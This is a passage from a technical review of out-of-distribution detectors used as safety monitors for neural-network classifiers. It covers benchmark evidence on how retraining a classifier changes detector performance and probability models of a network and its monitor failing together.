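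A monitor can also measure how the features would change if the input changed slightly, as ODIN does when it calculates a gradient. With a feature h = x², the inputs 3 and −3 both produce 9, but the slope is 6 at the first and −6 at the second. *DUO* (2026), which studies detectors built on image-generating networks, constructs a case in which the squared slope is 1 for every in-distribution input and 4 for every OOD input.

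These additions give the monitor more information but make it depend on more of the network. Someone must also choose a weight for each layer. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) notes that Lee and colleagues fitted the layer weights of their Mahalanobis detector on OOD images, so they had a separate set of weights for each OOD dataset.

### The case against classifier-based detection

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) include this limit in a broader criticism of OOD detection, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, the extended version of an ICML position paper. They argue that training a classifier only on in-distribution classes does not require it to learn what separates those classes from everything else. An input can come from a different distribution without producing unusual features or making the network uncertain about its class.

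In one demonstration, a small ResNet learned to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. The network had not needed to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog to tell cats from airplanes and trucks.

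Li and colleagues estimated how well, at best, the features of networks trained on ImageNet could separate in-distribution from OOD images. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both kinds of image and tested it on held-out examples. They treat the gap between its AUROC and 1 as irreducible error. On a difficult set of classes from outside ImageNet, the gap was over 0.05 even for a very large version of DINOv2, a network pre-trained on internet-scale data. "Irreducible" is too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot, and Li and colleagues themselves call the oracle a proxy.

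Much of the remaining error came from features that were irrelevant to the particular OOD set. When Li and colleagues used the OOD images to select the most useful directions in feature space, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by over 10 percentage points on average. But directions that suited one OOD set made detection worse on others, so an engineer who doesn't know which OOD inputs the system will encounter has no basis for choosing among them.

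Logit-based detectors had additional problems. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, which makes the network uncertain even though the photographs are in-distribution. The detectors separated these from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The network was also as confident about photographs of striped textures, which were OOD, as about ordinary images, and the detectors performed close to chance on them.

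Li and colleagues also test several proposed remedies. To test adding an "unknown" class, they trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown. It correctly treated bottles and cans as unknown but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. Outlier exposure trains the network to be uncertain on a sample of OOD images. It improved detection on most of their tests with new classes, but cut accuracy by over 10% on familiar classes under altered conditions. Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about the network's parameters, which shrinks as the in-distribution training set grows, even though there are as many OOD inputs as before.

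### How far the replies go

Learning theory may explain why detectors can work despite arguments of this kind. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) distinguishes uniform from non-uniform learnability. Roughly, a uniform guarantee requires one amount of training data to suffice for every problem in a family, while a non-uniform guarantee lets the amount vary with the problem. The paper shows that OOD detection is often learnable non-uniformly even where a uniform guarantee is impossible, and suggests that this may explain its practical success. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that OOD detection is hopeless in general, but it does not help with two inputs whose features are identical.

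*CORE* (2026) also provides evidence that classifiers keep more useful information than their logits show. It splits a network's features into a part that reflects the network's confidence and a residual that logit-based detectors cannot use. The residual also helps to separate in-distribution from OOD images. A score that combined the two parts had an average AUROC of 0.849 across five pairings of network and dataset, and ranked first in three of them. So a network trained only to classify may still pick up useful information about unfamiliar inputs, but nothing guarantees that it will.

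That information is harder to find without OOD examples. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, responds directly to the position paper and calls his results complementary. He ran each input 26 times, switching off different sets of the network's internal components, and recorded how the features moved. Across 19 settings, a linear classifier trained with labelled OOD examples separated OOD from in-distribution inputs with AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector fitted only to in-distribution data matched this performance. The measurements usually contained the necessary information, but these detectors could not identify which part of it mattered.

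Balachandran's preprint also shows why bad benchmark results should be read with caution. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance, at flagging office memos as OOD. But the network had been trained on memos, and the detector's reference data included them. After he removed memos from the training and reference data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. The dogs in Li and colleagues' demonstration were absent from training, so this mistake does not explain their result.

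Their oracle faces a different objection. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* warns that a classifier fitted to one OOD dataset may learn to recognise that dataset's peculiarities, and it will then do just as well on held-out images from the same dataset. An oracle's high score may therefore overstate how much the features reveal about unfamiliar inputs in general. If so, real detectors are closer to what is achievable than they appear, but the features are also less informative than the oracle suggests.

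*Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) shows that giving a monitor its own network, a natural conclusion to draw from the position paper, can fail for the same reason. The paper considers networks trained without class labels, on a substitute task such as recognising that two altered images come from the same photograph. Its theorem divides the input into two independent parts, as the metal-parts example does. If the substitute task requires only one part and the network keeps only what the task requires, its features contain nothing about the other part. When the class labels depend on that other part, no detector using those features can identify new classes. Real networks rarely discard all the information a task doesn't require, but Yang, Yu and Desell argue that detection is already unreliable when the features contain only a little of the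 relevant information.

This kind of failure can be specific to one type of unfamiliar image. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) tested a separate network by applying the Mahalanobis distance to features from a small, frozen DINOv2 model. With thresholds set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, the detector missed 0.35% of images from outside the domain of colon tissue, but 100% of images from unfamiliar classes within it. For satellite photographs, the miss rates were 0.19% and 65.13%. The separate network's features captured the general type of image well but the distinctions between classes poorly.

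Modelling the input distribution directly does not guarantee the best detection either. In an example from Li and colleagues, in-distribution values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A monitor that uses the exact in-distribution curve treats values far from 0 in either direction as unusual, which gives an AUROC of about 0.855. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, ranks larger values as more unusual and gets about 0.921. Zhang and Wischik's *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* argues for using the ratio of an input's likelihoods under two models, one for in-distribution data and one standing in for OOD data. In this example the ratio also reaches 0.921, but only because the location of the OOD data is known.

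The position paper's criticisms are somewhat weaker if the monitor is meant to catch errors. Li and colleagues count it as a failure when a detector rejects an ambiguous in-distribution photograph. But the network is more likely to misclassify such a photograph, so a safety engineer might want it rejected. Krumpl and colleagues found that the maximum softmax probability responds strongly to whether the network is correct. *A Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2024) describes OOD detectors' confusion of misclassified in-distribution images with OOD images as an overlooked limitation, but that confusion could be useful in an error detector. Confident mistakes, like those on the striped textures, are a problem whether the monitor is meant to catch errors or OOD inputs.

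### The target and the monitor's inputs

The ideal error detector depends on the network, but a monitor does not necessarily have to read the network's activations. Whether a network with fixed weights is wrong about an image depends only on the image, so a monitor could in principle detect errors from the image alone. Doing so perfectly would be as hard as the original task. If a network sorts pictures into cats and dogs, a monitor that rejected exactly the wrong answers would also reveal the right ones, since a picture wrongly labelled "cat" must show a dog.

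The colour monitor for metal parts uses no value from the network, but retraining can still make it useless. Suppose the red parts are a different product, and an engineer retrains the network to recognise them as a third class. The monitor still rejects red parts, but every rejection is now a false alarm.

An energy detector scores images using the network's logits, so retraining the network on the same data can change every image's score. On a benchmark of new classes, however, the images the detector should reject are the same for every network trained on the same classes.

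## Experiments that change the classifier and keep the detector

In a benchmark of new classes, the inputs a detector should flag are the same for every network, so any change in its performance from one network to another comes from the values it reads from them. Krumpl and colleagues relied on this when they tested the same 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50.

### 56 versions of one classifier

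All 56 networks have the same layers and learned from the same ImageNet photographs, but their training differed. One is the original ResNet-50, the baseline, which classifies 76.19% of test images correctly. Fifteen used adversarial training (training on adversarial images) at strengths from zero upwards. Another 22 used augmentations, which distort, restyle or blend the training images. Seven began with contrastive or self-supervised learning, where a network learns which images belong together before its final layer learns the classes. Ten used improved recipes that combine several techniques, and the last kept some of its filters at random values.

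The eight OOD datasets fall into four categories. The two "near" sets contain classes similar to ImageNet's, and the three "far" sets contain less similar pictures, such as plants, animals and textures. The two "extreme" sets contain small images of handwritten digits and clothing. The "synthetic" set contains artificial images that imitate problems such as sensor failure.

Fixing the architecture removes an ambiguity from earlier comparisons. If a large new network is both more accurate and better at supporting OOD detection than a small old one, the improvement in detection could come from its accuracy, its size, or the kind of activations its layers produce. Fixing the training data removes another ambiguity, because a network trained on a much larger collection might already have seen the supposedly unfamiliar classes.

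Krumpl and colleagues also refitted every detector for each network. They recomputed its statistics from the training images and retuned settings such as ReAct's percentile on a validation set that included OOD images. Their results therefore apply to a monitor that an engineer refits this way after each change to the network. They don't show how a monitor would perform with its old settings, though it would probably do worse.

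### Accuracy as a guide to detection

Before this study, many researchers expected better classifiers to give better OOD detection without extra effort. Krumpl and colleagues trace this belief to several papers, including *Open-Set Recognition* by Vaze and colleagues (2022), which found that more accurate classifiers were better at recognising new classes. Most of this earlier work varied the architecture along with the training and tested only a few detectors, often just the maximum softmax probability.

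That detector, the maximum softmax probability, should have a higher AUROC when the network is more accurate. Its overall AUROC is an average of one figure for in-distribution images the network classifies correctly and another for those it gets wrong, weighted by how common each kind is. Across the 56 networks, it separated OOD images from correctly classified ones with an average AUROC of 0.907, but from misclassified ones with only 0.677. If those two figures stayed constant, a network with 54.55% accuracy would have an overall AUROC of 0.803, and one with 76.19% accuracy would have 0.852. Raising accuracy to 80.92% would add only about 0.011. So accuracy matters most when it is low, and even a modest deterioration in an accurate network's features could cancel the gain from a small improvement in its accuracy.

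AUROC rose with accuracy and then fell. Krumpl and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rank items in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and near 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 for networks up to the baseline's accuracy, −0.082 for networks from the baseline upwards, and 0.04 over all the networks. The same pattern appeared when they counted only correctly classified images, so the changing mix of right and wrong answers cannot explain all of it.

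The rising part depends heavily on adversarially trained networks, which make up most of those below the baseline. Adversarial training lowers accuracy and also narrows the gaps between logits, so the correlation of 0.38 may reflect the amount of adversarial training more than accuracy itself.

Results for individual networks are more informative than the correlation of −0.082, which is so close to zero that it could suggest accurate networks are no worse for detection. All three correlations are reported as highly significant, but a correlation of 0.04 can reach that level only when the calculation pools thousands of scores, and scores from the same network aren't independent evidence about accuracy. The miss rates below are averages over all 21 detectors and all eight OOD datasets, with each threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. TorchVision and timm are widely used software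 libraries that supply training recipes.

| Training | Accuracy | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest adversarial training | 54.55% | 73.24% |
| Original recipe (baseline) | 76.19% | 42.05% |
| timm A3 | 77.45% | 72.55% |
| AutoAugment | 77.52% | 40.22% |
| timm A1 | 80.14% | 57.85% |
| timm A1h | 80.15% | 69.05% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 62.90% |

Twenty-six of the networks were more accurate than the baseline, and 24 of those had a higher average miss rate. The two exceptions were trained with the augmentation methods AutoAugment and AugMix. All ten networks with improved training recipes had higher average miss rates than the baseline, ranging from 47.5% to 72.6%. Among the more accurate networks, though, accuracy hardly predicts which will have the highest miss rate. The AutoAugment and timm A3 networks differ by 0.07 percentage points in accuracy but by 32 points in miss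 rate.

Replacing the baseline with the TorchVision 2 network raises accuracy by almost five points, but the average detector then misses about 50% more OOD images. An engineer who checked only accuracy would not notice this. Checking calibration error would not help much more, because its correlation with AUROC was −0.17, and the adversarially trained networks accounted for nearly all of that.

### How much depends on the pairing

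Detectors differed widely, which the averages don't show. As classifier accuracy rose towards the baseline, detection with maximum softmax probability improved steeply, while detection with nearest-neighbour distance improved only modestly. Beyond the baseline, SCALE and ReAct became considerably worse, while GRAM, which uses layers throughout the network, hardly declined.

Krumpl and colleagues measured this with an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in scores among its sources. A source's main effect is the variation it explains by itself. For example, the detector has a main effect if one detector beats another by the same margin on every network. An interaction between detector and network is the variation that remains because the margin depends on the network.

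Suppose detector X has an AUROC of 0.90 on one network and 0.70 on another, while detector Y has 0.80 on both. Both detectors average 0.80, so the detectors' main effect is zero. The choice of detector still matters, because X is better than Y on the first network and worse on the second. The average AUROC is 0.85 on the first network and 0.75 on the second. That difference accounts for half the variation, and the interaction between detector and network accounts for the other half. If X had scored 0.90 and 0.80, and Y 0.80 and 0.70, there would be no interaction, and an engineer could pick X without knowing which network it would monitor.

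The shares in the real experiment were as follows.

| Source of variation in AUROC | Share |
|---|---|
| OOD category | 34.22% |
| Pairing of network and detector (interaction) | 21.05% |
| Network alone | 9.69% |
| Detector alone | 7.08% |
| Network, detector and OOD category in combination | 8.66% |
| Detector and OOD category in combination | 5.30% |
| Network and OOD category in combination | 3.39% |
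| Unexplained | 10.62% |

The pairing of network and detector explains more than the separate shares of the network and the detector combined. This is the most direct evidence so far against assessing a post-hoc detector by itself. If a detector's quality stayed the same from network to network, the detector would explain much more than 7.08% and the pairing much less than 21.05%.

Some interaction would appear by chance in a table with this many cells. The F ratio is about 1 when an effect is no larger than the unexplained variation would produce. For the pairing it was 8.47, so chance accounts for little of that effect. The combination of all three factors had an F ratio of only 1.16, so most of its 8.66% is probably noise.

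The near-OOD datasets partly hide the interaction because they are hard for every detector on every network. When Krumpl and colleagues left them out, the pairing's share of the variance rose to 33.4% (33.9% in a supplementary table). When they left out the far-OOD datasets instead, it fell to 16.5%. The networks and detectors were the same in both cases, so a variance share can depend heavily on which datasets are tested.

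The share also depends on which networks are included. More than a quarter of the 56 had undergone adversarial training, some of it strong enough to reduce the network's accuracy by a fifth or more, and few engineers would deploy those. Minor updates to one product would probably vary less. The 21.05% share means that, across a broad sample of training methods, a large part of the result is not explained by how good the detector is on average and how favourable the network is on average. It doesn't predict how much a particular update will change a monitor's AUROC.

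### Why training changes suit some detectors and not others

ReAct suits ordinarily trained networks because its clipping exploits a difference between in-distribution and OOD images in the baseline's penultimate layer. In-distribution images produce a nearly constant average activation across the features, while the averages for OOD images are lower and vary more from feature to feature. Researchers have mostly tested ReAct on ordinarily trained networks.

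Krumpl and colleagues examined the features of four networks to find out what newer training changes: the baseline, one trained with MixUp, one with CutMix, and TorchVision 2, which uses both along with label smoothing and other techniques. With heavier regularisation, the features varied less from image to image and spread over fewer effective dimensions. The fraction of activations close to zero was more than a hundred times higher in the TorchVision 2 network than in the baseline.

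The effect on two detectors is large. The figures are miss rates on iNaturalist, a dataset of plant and animal photographs, with each detector again accepting 95% of in-distribution images.

| Network | Maximum logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30.62% | 16.75% |
| MixUp | 57.70% | 40.46% |
| CutMix | 70.93% | 58.51% |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.52% | 88.55% |

ReAct misses about half as many OOD images as the maximum logit on the baseline, but more than the maximum logit on TorchVision 2. A detector that assigned scores at random would miss 95%, so ReAct is only slightly better than chance on TorchVision 2, even though that classifier is the most accurate of the 56. The reversal in the detectors' ranking between the first row and the last is the same kind of interaction as the one between X and Y.

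These measurements support the proposed mechanism but don't quite prove it. The four networks differ in several ways at once, and nobody has tested, for example, whether ReAct fails when only the sparsity of the features changes. But MixUp and CutMix do provide two intermediate steps, and both detectors get worse at each one.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* tested a more isolated change: adding CenterLoss, a term in the training objective that pulls each image's features towards the centre of its class. It trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, and used a detector that combined a Mahalanobis distance with two other measures. With CenterLoss, accuracy rose from 93.11% to 93.40%, but the average AUROC over three OOD datasets fell from 0.948 to 0.937. The fall was largest on house-number photographs, from 0.937 to 0.916.

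The suggested explanation is that tight clusters distort the covariance on which the Mahalanobis distance relies, or leave less room to recognise inputs that fall between classes. But the evidence is thin, because the comparison used only one random seed (one set of random choices, such as the starting weights). Over five seeds, the version with CenterLoss had an average AUROC of 0.934 with a spread of 0.0085, so a difference of 0.012 from a single pair of runs could be partly luck. The detector's final stage had also learned from house-number photographs, though not the ones in the test. A variant that learned only from random noise scored about the same, so the photographs probably didn't produce the result.

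One of the 56 ImageNet networks offers some support for the role of compact clusters. It was trained with supervised contrastive learning, which also pulls images of the same class together. It was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the baseline and had an average miss rate of 63.43%. The effect was in the same direction and much larger, but other training details also differed, so this network can't confirm the role of compact clusters.

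### Detectors that transfer better

The AUROC of GRAM and fDBD varies less from network to network than that of most detectors. GRAM computes products of pairs of features in layers from shallow to deep and compares them with values from the training images. fDBD estimates how far an input's features lie from the boundary at which the network would change its prediction. Neither depends much on the absolute size of the activations. GRAM's AUROC was on average 1.74 points lower on the other networks than on the baseline, with a spread of 3.24, and fDBD's was 2.17 points lower, with a spread of 2.38.

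Those spreads are still large enough to matter. If GRAM's losses follow a bell curve, it would lose 5 points or more on about one network in six. An engineer could reasonably expect GRAM to lose less than ReAct when the training recipe changes, but could not rely on the old AUROC for the new network.

SCALE still came first when Krumpl and colleagues ranked the 21 detectors on each network and averaged the ranks. Its mean rank was 5.15 (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 6.22), against 6.54 for GRAM (5.84 to 7.24). SCALE was excellent on many networks and mediocre on some, which suits someone who can test it on the network they will use. For someone who must choose a monitor now and expects other people to retrain the network later, GRAM's narrower range may matter more than SCALE's better average rank.

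The paper accordingly advises practitioners that the leading detectors from established benchmarks are usually a safe choice for a network with ordinary training. For a network trained with heavy regularisation or a customised recipe, it recommends either using detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours and GRAM, or running a new evaluation on that network.

Krumpl and colleagues also measured how well detectors separate correctly classified in-distribution images from misclassified ones.

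| Detector | Correct images from misclassified ones | Correct images from OOD | Misclassified images from OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| GRAM | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

GRAM's score contains no usable information about whether the network has classified an ordinary image correctly. This helps when the aim is to detect OOD inputs, because GRAM does not flag a familiar object as new when the photograph is merely hard to classify. It also helps to explain why GRAM still works well when the classifier is changed, since a score unrelated to a network's errors is less likely to change when those errors do. But a system that relied on GRAM alone would catch mistakes on ordinary images no better than random rejection would. By contrast, the maximum softmax probability is the best of the three at finding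 the network's errors, and its ranking of OOD images depends heavily on which in-distribution images the network gets right.

So the detector that depends least on the particular network also provides the least information about it. Three detectors are too few to establish a general rule, but the paper reports the same tendency across the full set. Detectors that use only the network's output show the largest gap between correctly classified and misclassified images, while those that use richer features show little gap.

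### Moving a threshold between networks

All the miss rates above use a new threshold for each network, and AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. Neither measure shows how well a deployed monitor would perform if it kept its old threshold after the network is updated.

The six-class network with doubled logits showed that an old threshold can let OOD inputs through. Suppose a network's maximum logits are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, and their mean is 15 on ordinary images and 9 on OOD images. The AUROC is 0.92, and a threshold of 10.07 accepts 95% of ordinary images and 36% of OOD images. If an update multiplies every logit by 5/3, the AUROC is still 0.92, but the same threshold accepts 84% of OOD images. If the update halves the logits instead, the threshold rejects 96% of ordinary images.

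The second failure would be obvious within minutes. A team that tracked only the monitor's alarms could mistake the first for an improvement, because false alarms would fall from 5% to about 0.1%. Accuracy would not change, so it would not reveal the problem either.

An engineer can correct either failure by resetting the threshold on ordinary images, which restores the false alarm rate. In the example, this also restores the old miss rate, but only because the update just rescaled the logits. Real retraining can change the miss rate even after the threshold is reset. With a threshold set for each network, the maximum logit missed 30.62% of iNaturalist images on the baseline and 77.52% on TorchVision 2.

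A routine check with ordinary images can therefore confirm that a monitor still raises false alarms at the intended rate, which matters for availability, but it can't show how many OOD images the monitor misses. To estimate the miss rate for the new network, which matters for safety, the engineer has to test the monitor on OOD images again. That takes more work, and the test images may not resemble those the system will encounter.

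The same applies to a detector's other settings. Krumpl and colleagues used OOD images to retune ReAct's percentile for each network, and ReAct still failed on TorchVision 2. A team without such images would have to keep the old percentile or guess a new one.

### Other architectures and random seeds

A study of one architecture can't show how detectors behave on others. OpenOOD v1.5, a standard benchmark from 2024 whose software Krumpl and colleagues used, had already suggested that researchers may have unintentionally tuned their detectors to convolutional networks such as ResNet. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, are often more accurate, but OOD detectors work less well on them.

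As a preliminary check, Krumpl and colleagues tested four vision transformers trained only on ImageNet. These were more accurate than the ResNets but no better for detection. Nearest neighbours and GRAM again performed fairly well, while detectors that reshape the activations deteriorated substantially. The results suggest that the main finding isn't peculiar to ResNet-50, but four networks are too few to estimate the size of the interaction.

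The study also has only one network for most training recipes, so it cannot separate the effect of a recipe from chance variation between runs. The spread of 0.0085 over five seeds in *Don't Collapse Your Features* gives a rough idea of that variation for one small network and one detector. Two recipes with equal accuracy, timm A1 and timm A1h, have average AUROCs of 0.847 and 0.757, a gap about ten times as large, which chance alone is unlikely to explain.

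In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) varied both the architecture and the seed of networks that predict physical properties of crystals, such as stiffness or refractive index, from the arrangement of the atoms. These are graph neural networks, which pass information between neighbouring atoms, and they output a number instead of a class. The benchmark covers four architectures, five properties and 15 ways of splitting the materials. One split, for example, leaves compounds containing nitrogen out of training and treats them as OOD. With three seeds for each network, this gave 264 settings and over 13,000 AUROC measurements.

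Fifteen detectors performed close to chance. The best, which uses the angle between a new material's features and those of the most similar training material, had an average AUROC of 0.531. Its averages for the four architectures were between 0.529 and 0.535. Detectors from image classification, including nearest neighbours and versions of ReAct and ASH, did no better. The energy score and the other logit-based detectors do not apply to these networks, which have no logits.

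This changes the network much more than a new training recipe does, and the detectors did worse than on image benchmarks, where AUROCs above 0.85 are common. Yu and colleagues suggest that one reason ASH did poorly is that removing weak activations suits the sparse features of a classifier, but the features of these networks are dense.

To test whether the features contained enough information to distinguish the two groups, Yu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on examples of both, as Li and colleagues did with their oracle. For refractive index and shear stiffness, its AUROC averaged about 0.60 and came close to 1 in some settings, so the detectors were missing information that the features contained. For the other three properties, it stayed at chance. They suggest that a network can predict resistance to compression, for instance, from coarse quantities such as density, so it need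 not retain the details of composition that would distinguish the groups.

That would match Li and colleagues' demonstration with cats and dogs, but the result needs checking. For resistance to compression and one other property, the networks' errors were almost identical on familiar and supposedly unfamiliar materials. Accidentally splitting the materials at random would also produce equal errors and a classifier at chance. Yu and colleagues report that the two groups differ substantially in chemical composition, which makes such a mistake less likely. It is still odd that a network's features would show no trace of whether a crystal contains oxygen.

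Across seeds, each detector's mean AUROC over the whole benchmark varied by about 0.003 or less. Individual settings varied more. In 25 of the 264, the linear classifier's AUROC fell on different sides of 0.55 depending on the seed, mostly for the property with the fewest materials. The variation within a setting matters more in practice because an engineer deploys a single network.

In seven settings, training collapsed with one of the three seeds. The network produced the same features for every material, so the detectors could not tell materials apart. The other two seeds produced normal networks from the same code and data. A collapse like this would at least be easy to notice, because a network with constant features also makes constant predictions.

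Detection was better in settings where the network did worse. In 153 of the 264 settings, the network's average error was higher on the OOD materials than on the familiar ones. Among these, each doubling of the ratio of OOD error to familiar error was associated with an increase of about 0.18 in the best detector's AUROC, and the ratio explained 45% of the variation. In the other 111, the network's average error was no higher on the OOD materials, so rejecting them would have had little benefit, and a detector should not be penalized heavily for failing to do so.

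For each of eight detectors, Yu and colleagues also tested whether rejecting the highest-scoring materials would remove the network's largest errors. On a scale where random rejection scores 0 and perfect rejection scores 1, the detectors' averages ranged from 0.14 to 0.37. The detectors barely distinguished familiar materials from unfamiliar ones, but their scores were related to the size of the network's errors.

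## Probability models of a network and its monitor failing together

AUROC and miss rates describe how well a detector sorts inputs. A safety engineer also needs the joint failure rate, which is how often the network errs and the monitor misses the error. If the fallback works whenever the monitor rejects a prediction, this is

P(joint failure) = P(network errs) × (1 − coverage).

Coverage here is the share of the network's own errors that the monitor catches. In Dario and colleagues' runway test, the box monitor's coverage was about 20%.

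The formula always holds, because it follows from the definition of conditional probability, but retraining the network can change the monitor's coverage as well as the network's error rate. Suppose a network errs on 1% of inputs and the monitor catches 90% of those errors, leaving undetected errors on 0.1% of inputs. Retraining then cuts the network's error rate to 0.2%, but mostly by removing errors that the monitor already caught. If the monitor catches only half of the remaining errors, the rate of undetected errors is still 0.1%. An engineer who multiplied the new error rate by the old miss rate of 10% would expect 0.02%.

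Engineers can measure coverage again, for instance in simulation, but they cannot confirm by direct testing that the network and its monitor fail together only very rarely, so it is appealing to multiply their separately measured failure rates.

### Inputs that are hard for both components

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority's answer. Software engineers once hoped that such programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and Knight and Leveson ran them all on the same million random inputs.

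Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. Some students had made the same mistake without consulting each other. Four, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. The experiment used one small application, and Knight and Leveson say they do not know whether the result extends to others.

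Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had a model that explains this kind of result. Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. If two programmers work separately, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the product of the failure rates. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard, so two components can be very reliable and still fail together far more often than multiplication predicts. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to two coins that don't affect each other but each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

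The gap can be much larger when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee describe a hypothetical population of programs with an average failure rate of 0.0002, in which about 99% of inputs cause no failures. A majority vote among five programs reduces the failure rate by a factor of about 100, whereas the independence calculation predicts a factor of more than 100,000.

To apply the model to a monitored network, suppose the monitor is a second classifier that labels each input itself and rejects the network's prediction if the two disagree. The monitor can miss an error only if it is also wrong. Counting every double error as a miss is slightly pessimistic, because the two could give different wrong answers. Suppose also that 1% of inputs are hard, such as images taken in fog. The network and the monitor are each wrong with probability 0.5 on hard inputs and 0.001 on the rest, and their errors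 are independent given the type of input.

Each component's overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00599. If the two failed independently, their joint failure rate would be the product of these rates, 0.000036. The true joint rate is 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.001², or about 0.0025, which is 70 times higher. About 83% of the network's errors are on hard inputs, where the monitor fails half the time. So the monitor is right on 99.4% of all inputs but catches only 58% of the network's errors.

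Littlewood and Miller extended the model to components built in different ways, each with its own difficulty function:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both components. If inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. The table shows how changes to the example affect coverage and the joint failure rate.

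| Change | Network's error rate | Coverage | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00599 | 58% | 0.0025 |
| Network never errs on ordinary inputs | 0.005 | 50% | 0.0025 |
| Network errs half as often on hard inputs | 0.00349 | 64% | 0.00125 |
| A different 1% of inputs is hard for the monitor | 0.00599 | 99.8% | 0.000011 |

In the second row, the network has improved by a sixth, but the system is no safer. In the last row, the joint failure rate is less than a third of the product of the two separate failure rates, although both components are as reliable as before.

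Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes measuring this as the ratio of the actual joint failure rate to the product of the separate rates. That ratio is about 70 in the first row and 0.3 in the last. Ghanem writes about AI models that check code written by other AI models. He expects ratios above 1 when the models share training data, but treats this as a hypothesis to test. He also cites two 2026 preprints that repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents as the programmers and found substantial common failures.

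### Where detectors differ from second classifiers

Most OOD detectors only accept or reject and give no answer of their own, so the natural figure to multiply by the network's error rate is how often the detector accepts. It is good for a second classifier to fail independently of the network, but a detector whose decisions are independent of the network's errors is useless, because it does no better than random rejection. The input monitor in the runway test did only slightly better than that.

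A detector that reads the network's activations also breaks the difficulty models' assumption that the two components fail independently once the input is fixed. That assumption is plausible if separate teams build the components, but less so if an engineer refits a box monitor to each newly trained network, because the same features then determine both the prediction and the monitor's decision.

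Suppose the network misclassifies a foggy image in half of all training runs, and the monitor, refitted after each run, accepts that image in half of them. If these failures are independent, a quarter of the runs end with an undetected error. If the monitor classes the features that cause the misclassification as ordinary, the share could be as high as half. If it classes them as unusual, the share could be zero. In all three cases, each component fails on the image in half of the runs, so knowing how hard an input is for each component is not enough to determine how often both fail.

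The models also describe an average over many possible pairs, whereas a network with fixed weights is either right or wrong about each image. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs even though the population they came from shows no such tendency. An engineer can therefore use the covariance to estimate what to expect from the next training run, but only testing the resulting network and its monitor together shows how their failures overlap.

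### A monitor that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, showed how to multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody would claim it is free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might be free of faults.

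For a complex component A and a simple component B, Littlewood and Rushby use the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that B would fail on at least one input.

1. A joint failure requires A to fail and B to fail on the same input.
2. If B fails on any input, it is imperfect. The joint failure rate is therefore at most P(A fails and B is imperfect).
3. Whether B is imperfect is a fact about B as a whole, so it does not vary from one input to the next. If the probability of imperfection is known, learning that A has failed on this input does not change it. The bound is therefore P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

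The third step would not work with B's failure rate. As Rushby explains in the slides *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, an input on which A fails is probably a difficult one, so B is more likely to fail on it too. The bound avoids this problem by assuming the worst case, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. If A fails on one input in 1,000 and B has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the joint rate is at most one in a million.

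In practice nobody knows either probability exactly, and an assessor's doubts about the two may be linked. Both components could rest on the same misunderstanding of what the system has to do, for example. Littlewood and Rushby put all such doubts into a separate probability, C, that a common fault defeats both components:

P(joint failure) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

When C is 0.00001 and the other two probabilities are each 0.001, the bound is about 0.000011, and over 90% of it comes from C. For a monitored system, the bound includes a similar term for shared parts such as sensors, which would cover a dirty camera lens.

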